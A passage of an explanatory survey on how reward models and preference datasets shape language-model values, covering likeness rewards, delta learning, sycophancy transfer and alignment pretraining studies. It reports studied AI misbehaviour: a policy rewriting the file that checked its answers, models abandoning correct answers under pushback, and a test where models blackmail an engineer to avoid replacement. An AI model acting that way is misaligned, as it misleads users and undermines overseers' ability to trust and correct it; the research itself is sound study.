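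Wiliński and colleagues published all these instructions, which makes PARED much easier to criticise than a filter built on an unexplained choice of web pages. But the instructions don't specify how much helpfulness to give up for a given gain in harmlessness. The plain average makes this trade-off explicit by giving the two equal weight. In PARED, the trade-off is spread over 44 weights and depends on how GPT-5.1 happened to balance the two.

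### Scoring against a reference answer

A discriminator compares an answer with the demonstrations as a group. Two other methods compare it with one good answer to the same prompt.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, built a reward model called POLAR that takes a prompt, a reference answer and a new answer, and scores how close the new answer is to the reference. They first collected answers from many language models and trained POLAR to score two answers from the same model as closer than two from different models. This step needs no human judgment, so they could do it on a very large scale. Then people ranked three answers to a prompt from best to worst, and the researchers used the best as the reference and trained POLAR to score the second-best as closer to it than the worst.

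After the second stage, POLAR's score combines resemblance with the annotators' preferences. The worst answer might share more words with the best one than the second-best does, but POLAR learns to place it further away because the annotators liked it less.

Dou and colleagues gave POLAR the best of several ranked answers as a reference and tested whether it preferred the second-best answer to the third-best. On science and technology questions, the larger version of POLAR chose correctly 81.0 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for the best existing reward model. On creative writing, it scored 85.5 percent, compared with 57.9 percent. The test favors POLAR because it has almost the same form as POLAR's second training stage, but the researchers also tested the other reward models with and without the reference and reported the better result.

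The training experiments with POLAR are more convincing. The researchers used POLAR's score as the reward for several models and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 47.4 to 56.3 and Qwen2.5-32B from 64.5 to 70.5. When they trained the same Qwen model to imitate the reference answers directly, it reached only 65.8, so the references were more useful for scoring the model's own attempts than as text to copy. But in the PARED experiments, the smaller Qwen model had a higher win rate with imitation alone than with PARED alone, and the likeness reward beat imitation only when the researchers added it after imitation.

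With POLAR, a developer can change which answers score well by supplying different reference answers, without retraining the reward model. People or a strong language model can write these references, and what they write determines what counts as a good answer to each prompt.

The second method uses an ordinary language model as the grader instead of a special reward model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline for the paper's own method. In the baseline, a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, received the prompt, the new answer and a reference answer by an expert or a stronger model. It graded the new answer from 1 to 10, and this grade was the reward. In the paper's own method, a language model first turned each reference answer into a rubric, a checklist of 7 to 20 criteria labelled by importance, and the judge graded with the rubric instead of the reference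 answer.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in each way and tested each version on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, for which physicians had written scoring criteria.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grades without a reference | 23.9% |
| Grades against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Grades with a checklist written without a reference | 32.0% |
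| Grades with a checklist written from a reference | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference raised the score by almost 8 points, and turning the reference into a checklist added another 4. HealthBench also scores answers with checklists, which probably helps models trained that way. Still, the last row suggests that developers needn't choose between examples and written criteria. A checklist derived from an example can work at least as well as the example, and a physician can read it and remove items.

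The checklist also shows how closely an answer must follow the reference. In one training prompt, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The dose in the reference is about 150 milliequivalents, so "about 150" is an essential criterion in the checklist. An answer with a different dose, or none, would lose points however good the reasons for it. A judge comparing answers with the reference directly might well penalise the same departure, but nobody could see the rule it was applying.

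### When training pushes too hard on likeness

A discriminator can use any difference between the demonstrations and the policy's answers, including differences nobody cares about. Researchers ran into this problem before they applied the method to language models. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) describes discriminators that relied on irrelevant details of what the expert and the learner saw. Its remedy was to stop the discriminator from telling the two apart using observations that contained no purposeful behaviour, such as the opening frames of each attempt. This requires knowing beforehand which details are irrelevant, and people may disagree about that for written answers.

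In language models, the discriminator often learns to use length as a cue. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using a discriminator that learned from pairs, much as an ordinary reward model does. In one experiment, they froze the discriminator before training the policy. After about 300 steps, the policy was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled GPT-5-Chat's.

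Wiliński and colleagues studied the same failure in more detail. They froze PARED's discriminators and used their scores to train the Qwen model that had already imitated the demonstrations. Its average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. By the end, the discriminators rated a randomly chosen demonstration as more expert than a randomly chosen answer from the model only 8 percent of the time.

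One of a developer's two defences against this is to refit the discriminator, so that a trick stops earning reward once the policy overuses it. When Wiliński and colleagues repeated the run with refitting, answers averaged 648 tokens at the end, and the policy beat the instruct version 85.8 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent when the discriminator was frozen. Ye and colleagues' policy also stayed stable for thousands of steps with refitting. It shared fewer short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than a model trained by plain imitation did, yet got higher grades, so a policy trained with a refitted likeness reward can copy less surface wording than one trained by imitation.

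The other defence is to use features that people can inspect. The frozen PARED discriminators had large positive weights on length, which pointed to the problem. A developer who sees this can remove length from the features. Without length, the frozen and refitted versions performed almost equally after imitation, at 83.7 and 84.6 percent.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write stories using a discriminator that they refitted continuously, but refitting was not enough without a good choice of features. When the discriminator read the full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short as the policy and discriminator adapted to each other. Training became steadier when another model first summarised each story's plot, style and tone and the discriminator read only the summary.

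PARED's features are also hard to interpret, even though there are only eight. Five are unnamed topics produced by a statistical program. Length counts for more in answers that score high for harmlessness and for less in answers that score high for helpfulness, so a developer who looked only at the main weight on length would misjudge its effect. Length was an easy shortcut to find because researchers already knew to look for it. A preference for a certain tone of reassurance would be much harder to spot.

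Even a likeness score that works as intended may reward answers that match the demonstrations in style but not in substance. Damani and colleagues trained a model to fix bugs in programs, with human-written fixes as demonstrations. Rewarding likeness alone taught it to make small, human-looking edits but didn't make the fixes more accurate. Rewarding only programs that passed their tests raised accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs. When they multiplied the two rewards, so that a fix got no reward unless it passed the tests, accuracy rose from 50 to 65 percent and the edits stayed small.

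Rewarding likeness can in turn protect against a flawed test. In another task, the model could earn the reward by altering the file that checked its answers. Models that were first trained to imitate the demonstrations and then rewarded for passing the test cheated more than 96 percent of the time, even with a penalty for straying from the starting model. Adding the likeness reward cut this to 1 percent, although a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator used it to distinguish the model's answers from demonstrations.

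Bug fixes come with tests, so a developer can find out when a reward model has rewarded the wrong thing because it resembled the demonstrations. No such test exists for an answer to a worried child, so PARED's developers had to rely on the judgment of another model, which followed instructions they had written themselves.

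## Preference datasets and the source of the preferred answers

Developers train reward models on preference datasets more often than on demonstrations alone. A preference dataset contains pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labeled as preferred. In some datasets the labels reflect opinions about the answers, but in others the developer decided in advance to label every answer from one model as preferred, regardless of content.

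### How a reward model learns from pairs

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the standard starting point. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that a judge who compares two answers prefers y₁ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

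With equal scores, each answer wins half the time. A lead of 1 point gives a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points gives 95 percent.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below.

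The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so the pairs determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. A reward model can therefore learn as much from two bad answers as from two good ones, as long as one is better than the other.

Developers can also skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of raising the reward while paying a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a starting model π_ref. The best policy π under that goal satisfies

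r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a developer can put the rest of the expression into the loss and train the policy directly on the pairs. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Both methods assume that one number per answer can explain everybody's choices. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) gives a counterexample: if most judges prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, no set of scores fits. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences don't fit the formula, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the developer sampled for comparison. The reward can then change even if the judges' preferences don't, much as a filter's ranking changes with its background set.

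### Why a two-source dataset rewards likeness

Suppose every preferred answer comes from source A and every rejected one from source B. Let A(y|x) and B(y|x) be the probabilities that each source gives answer y to prompt x. Someone who sees two unlabelled answers, y₁ and y₂, has two possibilities to weigh. Either A wrote y₁ and B wrote y₂, or the other way round. The chance that y₁ is the preferred answer is therefore

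A(y₁|x) B(y₂|x) / (A(y₁|x) B(y₂|x) + A(y₂|x) B(y₁|x))

Now write ρ(y) for the density ratio A(y|x) / B(y|x), and divide the top and bottom by B(y₁|x) B(y₂|x):

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = ρ(y₁) / (ρ(y₁) + ρ(y₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with ρ(y) in place of exp(r(x, y)), so the ideal reward is

r(x, y) = log(A(y|x) / B(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt

A pretraining filter ranks documents by the same kind of ratio, with the reference corpus as A and the web as B. The developer specified what counts as better by choosing the two sources, and the formula includes no judgments of individual answers.

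Preference training can push a model well past its exemplars, whereas a filter stops at its cutoff. Substituting the ideal reward into Rafailov and colleagues' equation gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) × ρ(y)^(1/β). With β at 0.1, training would in theory raise the ratio ρ(y) to the tenth power. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in an experiment on bold headings. The model normally wrote about 6 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with 3 headings lowered its average to 4.4. But training it with DPO to prefer answers with 3 headings to answers with 2 raised the average to 81, and nearly every word became a heading.

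### Always preferring the larger model

Geng and colleagues proposed using this contrast on purpose. They started from the recipe for Tülu 3, an open assistant model from the Allen Institute for AI, in which strong models answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers. They removed the GPT-4o scoring, had a model with 3 billion parameters write every preferred answer, and had one with 1.5 billion write every rejected answer. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average score on 11 benchmarks. They call the method delta learning, after the gap between the two models.

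*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the preference data for Olmo 3. In about half of it, 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. In a similar number of pairs, the answers came from a pool of 23 models and GPT-4.1 judged them.

One could defend labelling the larger model's answer as preferred on the grounds that larger models usually write better answers, so no judge is needed. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) offers some support. It used the logarithm of the density ratio between a stronger and a weaker model directly as a reward, and tested it on pairs whose labels people had verified. Across 221 combinations of models, the reward agreed with the labels more often when the gap between the two models was wider, and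 did little better than guessing when there was no gap. It worked best when the weaker model had not been trained on preferences. The full method also put written instructions and a few worked examples before each prompt, so a handful of examples can steer the labels for an entire dataset. The instructions and examples were different for safety, for code and mathematics, and for difficult chat. With them, one pair of models scored 82.6 on the test.

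But the larger model's answers also differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Say it uses bullet points in 80 percent of its answers and the smaller model uses them in 30 percent. In pairs where only one answer has bullet points, that answer is the preferred one 90 percent of the time. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well such a feature predicts the label over all pairs, if the only option on ties is to guess:

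accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_A − p_B|

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of each source's answers that have the feature. For the bullet points, this gives 75 percent. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the gap stays the same.

Curci and colleagues kept the prompts of an existing preference dataset and replaced its answers with ones from a single pair of models. Training on the original dataset, which had answers from many models and a language model as judge, raised a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model's average score on four tests by 4.8 points. Training on the single-pair versions lowered it by an average of 0.1 points. This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' result, but the disagreement is hard to settle because the two teams trained different models on different prompts. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that the two kinds of pairs improved different skills,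 and used both.

Mixing many sources makes a feature such as bullet points less predictive of which answer is preferred, because the model that uses them more doesn't always give the preferred answer. Mixing doesn't remove a habit that better models share, such as writing longer answers. Before filtering, the preferred answer in a fifth of Olmo 3's larger-versus-smaller pairs was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. The gap was nearly as large in the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, with the preferred answer at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of them.

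Blank and colleagues found that the habit of abandoning a correct answer when challenged also carries over, though it is less visible. They asked models factual questions, waited for a correct answer, and then objected with something like "That's wrong!" The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave in 12 percent of the time before preference training and 32 percent afterwards. After training on the Qwen pairs alone, it gave in 35 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent when the labels on those pairs were reversed. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so rewarding a model for resembling the larger one also rewards it for giving in.

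They then trained 15 models on answers from other pairs within the same model families. The logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' rates of giving in explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger models tend to give in more, so this correlation can't fully separate the habit of giving in from the other effects of size. Reversing the labels provides stronger evidence because it left the prompts and answers unchanged.

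A two-source dataset can avoid much of this if the sources differ in little except the trait the developer wants. *RightDiff* (2026) trains partly on pairs of programs, one correct and the other a copy with a bug added on purpose. The makers of those pairs also deleted comments that gave the bug away, so that a model couldn't find the right answer from style. It is much harder to rewrite a piece of personal advice so that it is worse in exactly one respect.

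### Where the formula fits and where it only resembles the practice

The two-source formula holds literally for the Qwen pairs and for a comparison that Wiliński and colleagues ran alongside PARED, their reward learned from demonstrations. They used DPO with GPT-5.1's demonstrations as the preferred answers and the small Qwen model's own answers as the rejected ones. When training started from the published assistant, the resulting model won 46.9 percent of comparisons with the original, which was not a clear change. When training started from a version that had already imitated the demonstrations, the resulting model won 82.0 percent, only slightly more than with imitation alone.

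The formula fits only loosely when one model writes both answers and a person picks between them. In that case, an answer's density among winners divided by its density among losers is w / (1 − w), where w is the chance that it beats another random answer from the same model. The reward model still learns to favour answers that resemble the winners, but the person determines what the winners have in common, rather than the developer's choice of source.

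Most well-known datasets fall between these cases. The table shows who wrote the answers and who chose between them in six datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes. The information on PRISM and Community Alignment, two collections of people's conversations with models, comes from *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026).

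| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Who decided which was preferred |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Anthropic's own models | Crowdworkers |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | Many language models | A proprietary language model |
| PRISM (2024) | Several models at first, then only the user's favourite | The user, rating each answer from 1 to 100 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | A pool of strong models | GPT-4o |
| Community Alignment (2025) | One Llama model | The user, picking one answer of four |
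| Olmo 3 (2025), first half | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B | Nobody, since the larger model always won |

### The judges and their instructions

The crowdworkers who judged the answers in HH-RLHF also wrote the prompts. They chatted with a model about anything they liked and picked one of two possible replies at each turn. In the helpfulness part, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the other reply counts as preferred.

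Anthropic used workers in the United States, mostly from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, after spot checks suggested that workers elsewhere produced lower-quality data. At one point about 20 people had supplied roughly 80 percent of the comparisons. The researchers chose which workers to keep mainly by how varied and sophisticated the workers' conversations were, guessing that good writers would also be good judges.

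Bai and colleagues deliberately gave crowdworkers few instructions. They told them that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 percent of the pairs they both judged, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Workers weren't expected to check facts, and they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. The reward model learned a similar weakness. In one test the researchers wrote by hand, it scored a fluent but inaccurate account of American presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance.

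"Preferred" doesn't mean the same thing throughout HH-RLHF. A reward model trained mainly on the helpfulness pairs did much worse than chance on the harmlessness pairs, and vice versa. A model trained on both handled both, so the balance between them depended partly on how many pairs of each kind Anthropic had collected. The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, but later batches added 74,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness.

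UltraFeedback replaced the crowdworkers with a language model, and researchers still rely on it. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), a study of reward models, UltraFeedback and a version of it converted to simple pairs supplied 89 percent of the pairs initially set aside for the final test. Geng and colleagues used UltraFeedback to show that preferred answers can improve a model even when they are weak. They removed every answer from a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. The model's average score started at 63.9. It fell to 56.1 when the model was trained to imitate the preferred answers, but rose to 64.5 when the model was trained with DPO to prefer them to the rejected ones. So a preferred answer isn't necessarily an example of what the developer wants, and may only be better than the rejected one.

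Ettinger and colleagues had the opposite problem when they tried to improve an older dataset by having better models write the answers. This brought no improvement, probably because the rejected answers had become almost as good as the preferred ones. They then deliberately chose pairs with a gap in quality, which worked.

Developers also decide which judgments to discard. Anthropic left out comparisons in which the worker reported only the weakest preference, and weighted the rest equally. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) draws on several public datasets, has a large Qwen model judge each pair again, and drops the pair if the model's judgment differs from the label. This removes mistakes, but it probably also removes pairs on which reasonable people differ, and any human judgment is kept only if the model's judgment matches it.

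For commercial models, outsiders usually know less than this. Chalkidis found that the companies he reviewed mostly explain how annotators compare answers, but give limited detail on how they select and train annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the labels. They also say little about how they choose prompts and filter the results.

### What people's preferences reveal about their values

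PRISM looks like a good source of data on values because some of its users deliberately discussed values or controversial subjects. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this while building Re³Culture, a dataset of people's stated values in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They had GPT-5.4 label the reasons that 200 PRISM users gave, in their own words, for preferring some answers to others in 775 such conversations. A user could give several reasons.

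| Reason given | Share of feedback |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Range of viewpoints | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the user's values or culture | 11.4% |

Yao and colleagues divided pairs of preferred and rejected answers into four groups by how far apart their values were. From the most similar group to the least, people mentioned values 5.7, 15.5, 13.9 and 10.4 percent of the time. They mentioned values least often when the answers barely differed, but beyond that, larger differences didn't lead to more mentions.

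These stated reasons may not be the real ones. Someone may call an answer helpful because it takes their side. PRISM's users also gave feedback on a whole conversation, not on each choice, so a reason can't always be matched to a pair. The true share of choices that depended on values could be well above 11.4 percent.

The finding also concerns values in a narrow sense, meaning beliefs about subjects such as family, religion or politics. Training on these pairs still teaches the model that helpful and accurate answers are better, which specifies values as much as a moral stance would. But a developer can't safely assume that the preferred answers reflect what users believe about those subjects. A user may well prefer an answer they disagree with if it is clearer and better informed, and the reward model will then learn to favour its opinions along with its clarity.

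Community Alignment's design may reduce this problem. One Llama model wrote all four answers, and the researchers sampled them to take different positions. The answers should therefore be closer in quality than answers from different models, so the user's choice should depend more on their views.

Yao and colleagues asked participants directly which values mattered for a question. Participants ranked those values and then wrote an answer. A model judged 95.3 percent of the answers consistent with the chosen values. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the figure was still 84.5 percent, so an answer is much weaker evidence of which value the participant ranked first. Two participants both thought media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation, but the one from Singapore ranked accurate information first, while the one from China ranked public safety and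 social order first. In a dataset that recorded only their preferred answers, they would appear to agree.

### Audits of the pairs

If asking people is too expensive, an auditor can try to classify the values in the text. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF into seven categories by hand, then trained a classifier and ran it on the whole dataset. About two thirds of the hand-labelled texts fell under seeking practical information or seeking knowledge, and only 3 percent fell under justice and human or animal rights. They conclude that the dataset underrepresents civic and social values.

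The audit's categories largely reflect what users asked about. A question about which branch of the military has the most personnel counts as knowledge, and few people ask a chatbot about justice. A reward model learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers, and the audit found almost no difference in how common each category was. Knowledge made up 33.84 percent of the preferred texts and 33.71 percent of the rejected ones, and justice and rights made up 1.76 percent of both. Under the two-source formula, a trait that is equally common in both gets no reward.

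Even that conclusion would be too strong. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair are identical until the final reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens of each, so in longer conversations it may never have reached that reply. An audit of what the dataset rewards would have to compare only the final replies.

Obi and colleagues also point to preferred answers that are plainly bad, such as a reply that went along with a request to make society less beneficial to women. In a set where workers tried to provoke harmful replies, "preferred" may mean only that the other reply was worse, so these answers may be less alarming than they would be if the label meant approval.

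Comparing the replies wouldn't have revealed the problem in Olmo 3 either. Blank and colleagues searched the preference data for users correcting a model's facts and found 11 cases in about 260,000 pairs. The model didn't give up a correct answer under pressure in any of them. They then used a method that traces a behaviour to the training pairs responsible for it, and removed up to 60,000 pairs, with little effect. Choosing the pairs that should have most strengthened the tendency to give in had hardly more effect than choosing pairs at random, although the same selection method worked on an older preference dataset. The tendency was spread thinly over the whole collection, and the clearest warning was the name of the model that had written the preferred answers.

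## How early choices persist in later training

A developer who chose a reference corpus carelessly can respond to most criticism of it by saying that later training with demonstrations, preference pairs and rewards will correct any odd preferences the filter gave the base model.

The reply depends on the tools used for correction not having the same fault, but a reward model may have it. Developers normally make a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference pairs, so it may keep some of that model's preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

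### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

The researchers tested ten open reward models from a public leaderboard, six that started from Meta's Llama 3 models and four from Google's Gemma 2. Each scored one-word answers to 54 prompts, half of them variants of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking for the worst thing.

The answers came from two word lists that psychologists use to measure values in text. One has words of agency, which concern a person's own goals ("success", "freedom"), and words of communion, which concern relationships ("love", "friends"). The other covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers ran the 54 prompts on 263 words from the first list and 2,040 from the second. In an earlier study, several of the same researchers had scored every token in the vocabulary, but on only a few prompts. A Gemma-based model gave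 its highest scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favored variants of "Freedom".

The larger test confirmed the pattern. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. These differences reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread, was 0.40 to 0.43, conventionally a medium effect.

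Llama-based models favored agency words only relative to Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring words included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models. These results don't show that Llama-based models value freedom above love. The second word list gives weaker evidence. A real difference in values should reverse between the two kinds of question, but only the difference for care words clearly did. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based ones did for both kinds, which looks more like a tendency to favor certain words than a difference in values.

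### The difference between two models as a reward

Christian and colleagues then found the same pattern in the underlying language models. It appeared in the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models assigned to the words, in both the assistant versions and the base models, so the difference existed before either company trained its models to act as assistants.

To search the whole vocabulary for differences, they reused the equation behind DPO, which links a reward to the policy that results from training on it. Let π₁ be Gemma and π₂ be Llama, and treat Llama as though someone had made it by training Gemma on a reward. That reward must have been

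r(x, y) = β log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt

Nobody made Llama this way, but the formula can express the differences between almost any two models as preferences. Apart from the scale β, it gives the reward a model would learn from a preference dataset in which Llama wrote every preferred answer and Gemma wrote every rejected one.

The raw formula exaggerates differences between words that neither model would use. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 5 percent and Llama gives it 40 percent. The logarithm of the ratio is 2.08. A stray symbol with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion gets 6.91 and would rank far above it. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

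score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

Here p is the word's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. "Freedom" now scores 0.47, and the symbol scores close to zero. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words such as "duty" and "obedience", and the score identified all ten.

For the "greatest thing" prompt, the comparison of a small Gemma with a small Llama ranked 85,517 tokens. "Freedom" came first and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

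### Training on identical preferences

The ten public reward models had different makers and training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the small assistant versions of Llama and Gemma and used the same preference pairs and training settings for both.

During training on Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed as scores for agency words rose in the Gemma version and scores for communion words rose in the Llama version. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through, and a gap remained at the end.

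The researchers repeated the training with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second collection, Unified Feedback. The source of the pairs made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 of them to overcome most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma, and its gap with Llama persisted even at the largest amount tested.

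Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. The team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and this method may also have preserved the base model's preferences.

These results show that the choice of base model matters, but not that a quality filter or a reference corpus caused the difference. Llama and Gemma come from different companies and differ in much more than the examples used to filter their data. The tests also rely mainly on single words, and a reward model's preference for "Freedom" as a one-word answer may be weak evidence of how it scores a page of advice.

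A direct test would be to pretrain several models from scratch on the same crawl, with the same architecture, recipe and number of tokens, changing only the exemplar set used to filter the data. One filter might use Wikipedia and another the forum answers and instructions from DataComp-LM. Each version would need several runs with different random seeds to show how much models differ by chance. Researchers would then give every model the same later training and compare the models' values, as well as the values of reward models built on them. The DataComp-LM comparison already had the first half of this design, but it measured test scores instead of values.

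### Changing what the pretraining text says about AI

The closest experiments change the training documents directly, without using an exemplar set. In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed in how much it discussed AI systems and in what it said about them. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text from which a word-based filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

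The researchers then gave each model two-choice questions in which one option had an AI do something bad, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad option.

| Text about AI | Questions that the synthetic documents were based on | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
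| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same training on demonstrations and preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about good behaviour chose badly 9 percent of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The effect of the good examples had lasted, but that of the bad ones had not, since the model that had read about bad behaviour ended up choosing badly less often than the ordinary one. The researchers trained only one model of each kind and left out the reinforcement learning that commercial developers now use heavily.

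In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) asked whether it matters when in pretraining a model is shown the values it should learn. They wrote a constitution setting out the values they wanted, and had a Qwen model add short first-person comments based on it to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. One model with 3 billion parameters saw the comments throughout pretraining, and another saw the same comments only near the end. After identical later training, the first model made the risky choice in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the second. In smaller models trained on less text, the difference was only about 4 points.

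Late comments protected at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The advantage of early comments in the dilemmas largely disappeared when later training used ordinary demonstrations instead of ones written in the same voice as the comments.

Other results on timing are mixed, and an earlier choice doesn't always last longer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding the good examples in the last 1 percent of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models for which the removal and rephrasing of harmful text began after 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20 to 60 percent often made the model most robust, especially after further training on harmless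 data. Starting at the beginning worked better when the developer also steered the model towards safe text as it wrote.

### When later training removes the effect

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a largely negative result. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model. During midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and assistant training, they trained copies of it on 340 million tokens of the *Alignment Pretraining* documents. Each copy then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, partly through reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

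On questions like the original ones, the copy that had read about good behaviour still did best and the one that had read about bad behaviour did worst, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, these two copies mostly behaved alike, and on some tests both did better than a copy that had read neither. On agent tasks, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that reading about AI misconduct of any kind may make the subject more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour later.

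Anthropic found a more lasting effect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the company's constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. In a test where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. The documents and models also differed, so the two results don't show which difference mattered.

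Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied the later training more systematically in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, and others trained on text about dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. All the models then learned the task from 8,192 demonstrations in which both rules gave the same answer.

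When the rules later conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, and the rate fell to 13 percent. When asked about the charter in conversation, the model still described and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

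Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect, even without conflicting examples. Training another model on text about the charter raised its rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points when later training used demonstrations, but by only 8 points when later training used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these results come from single runs in one artificial setting.

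### How much later training can correct

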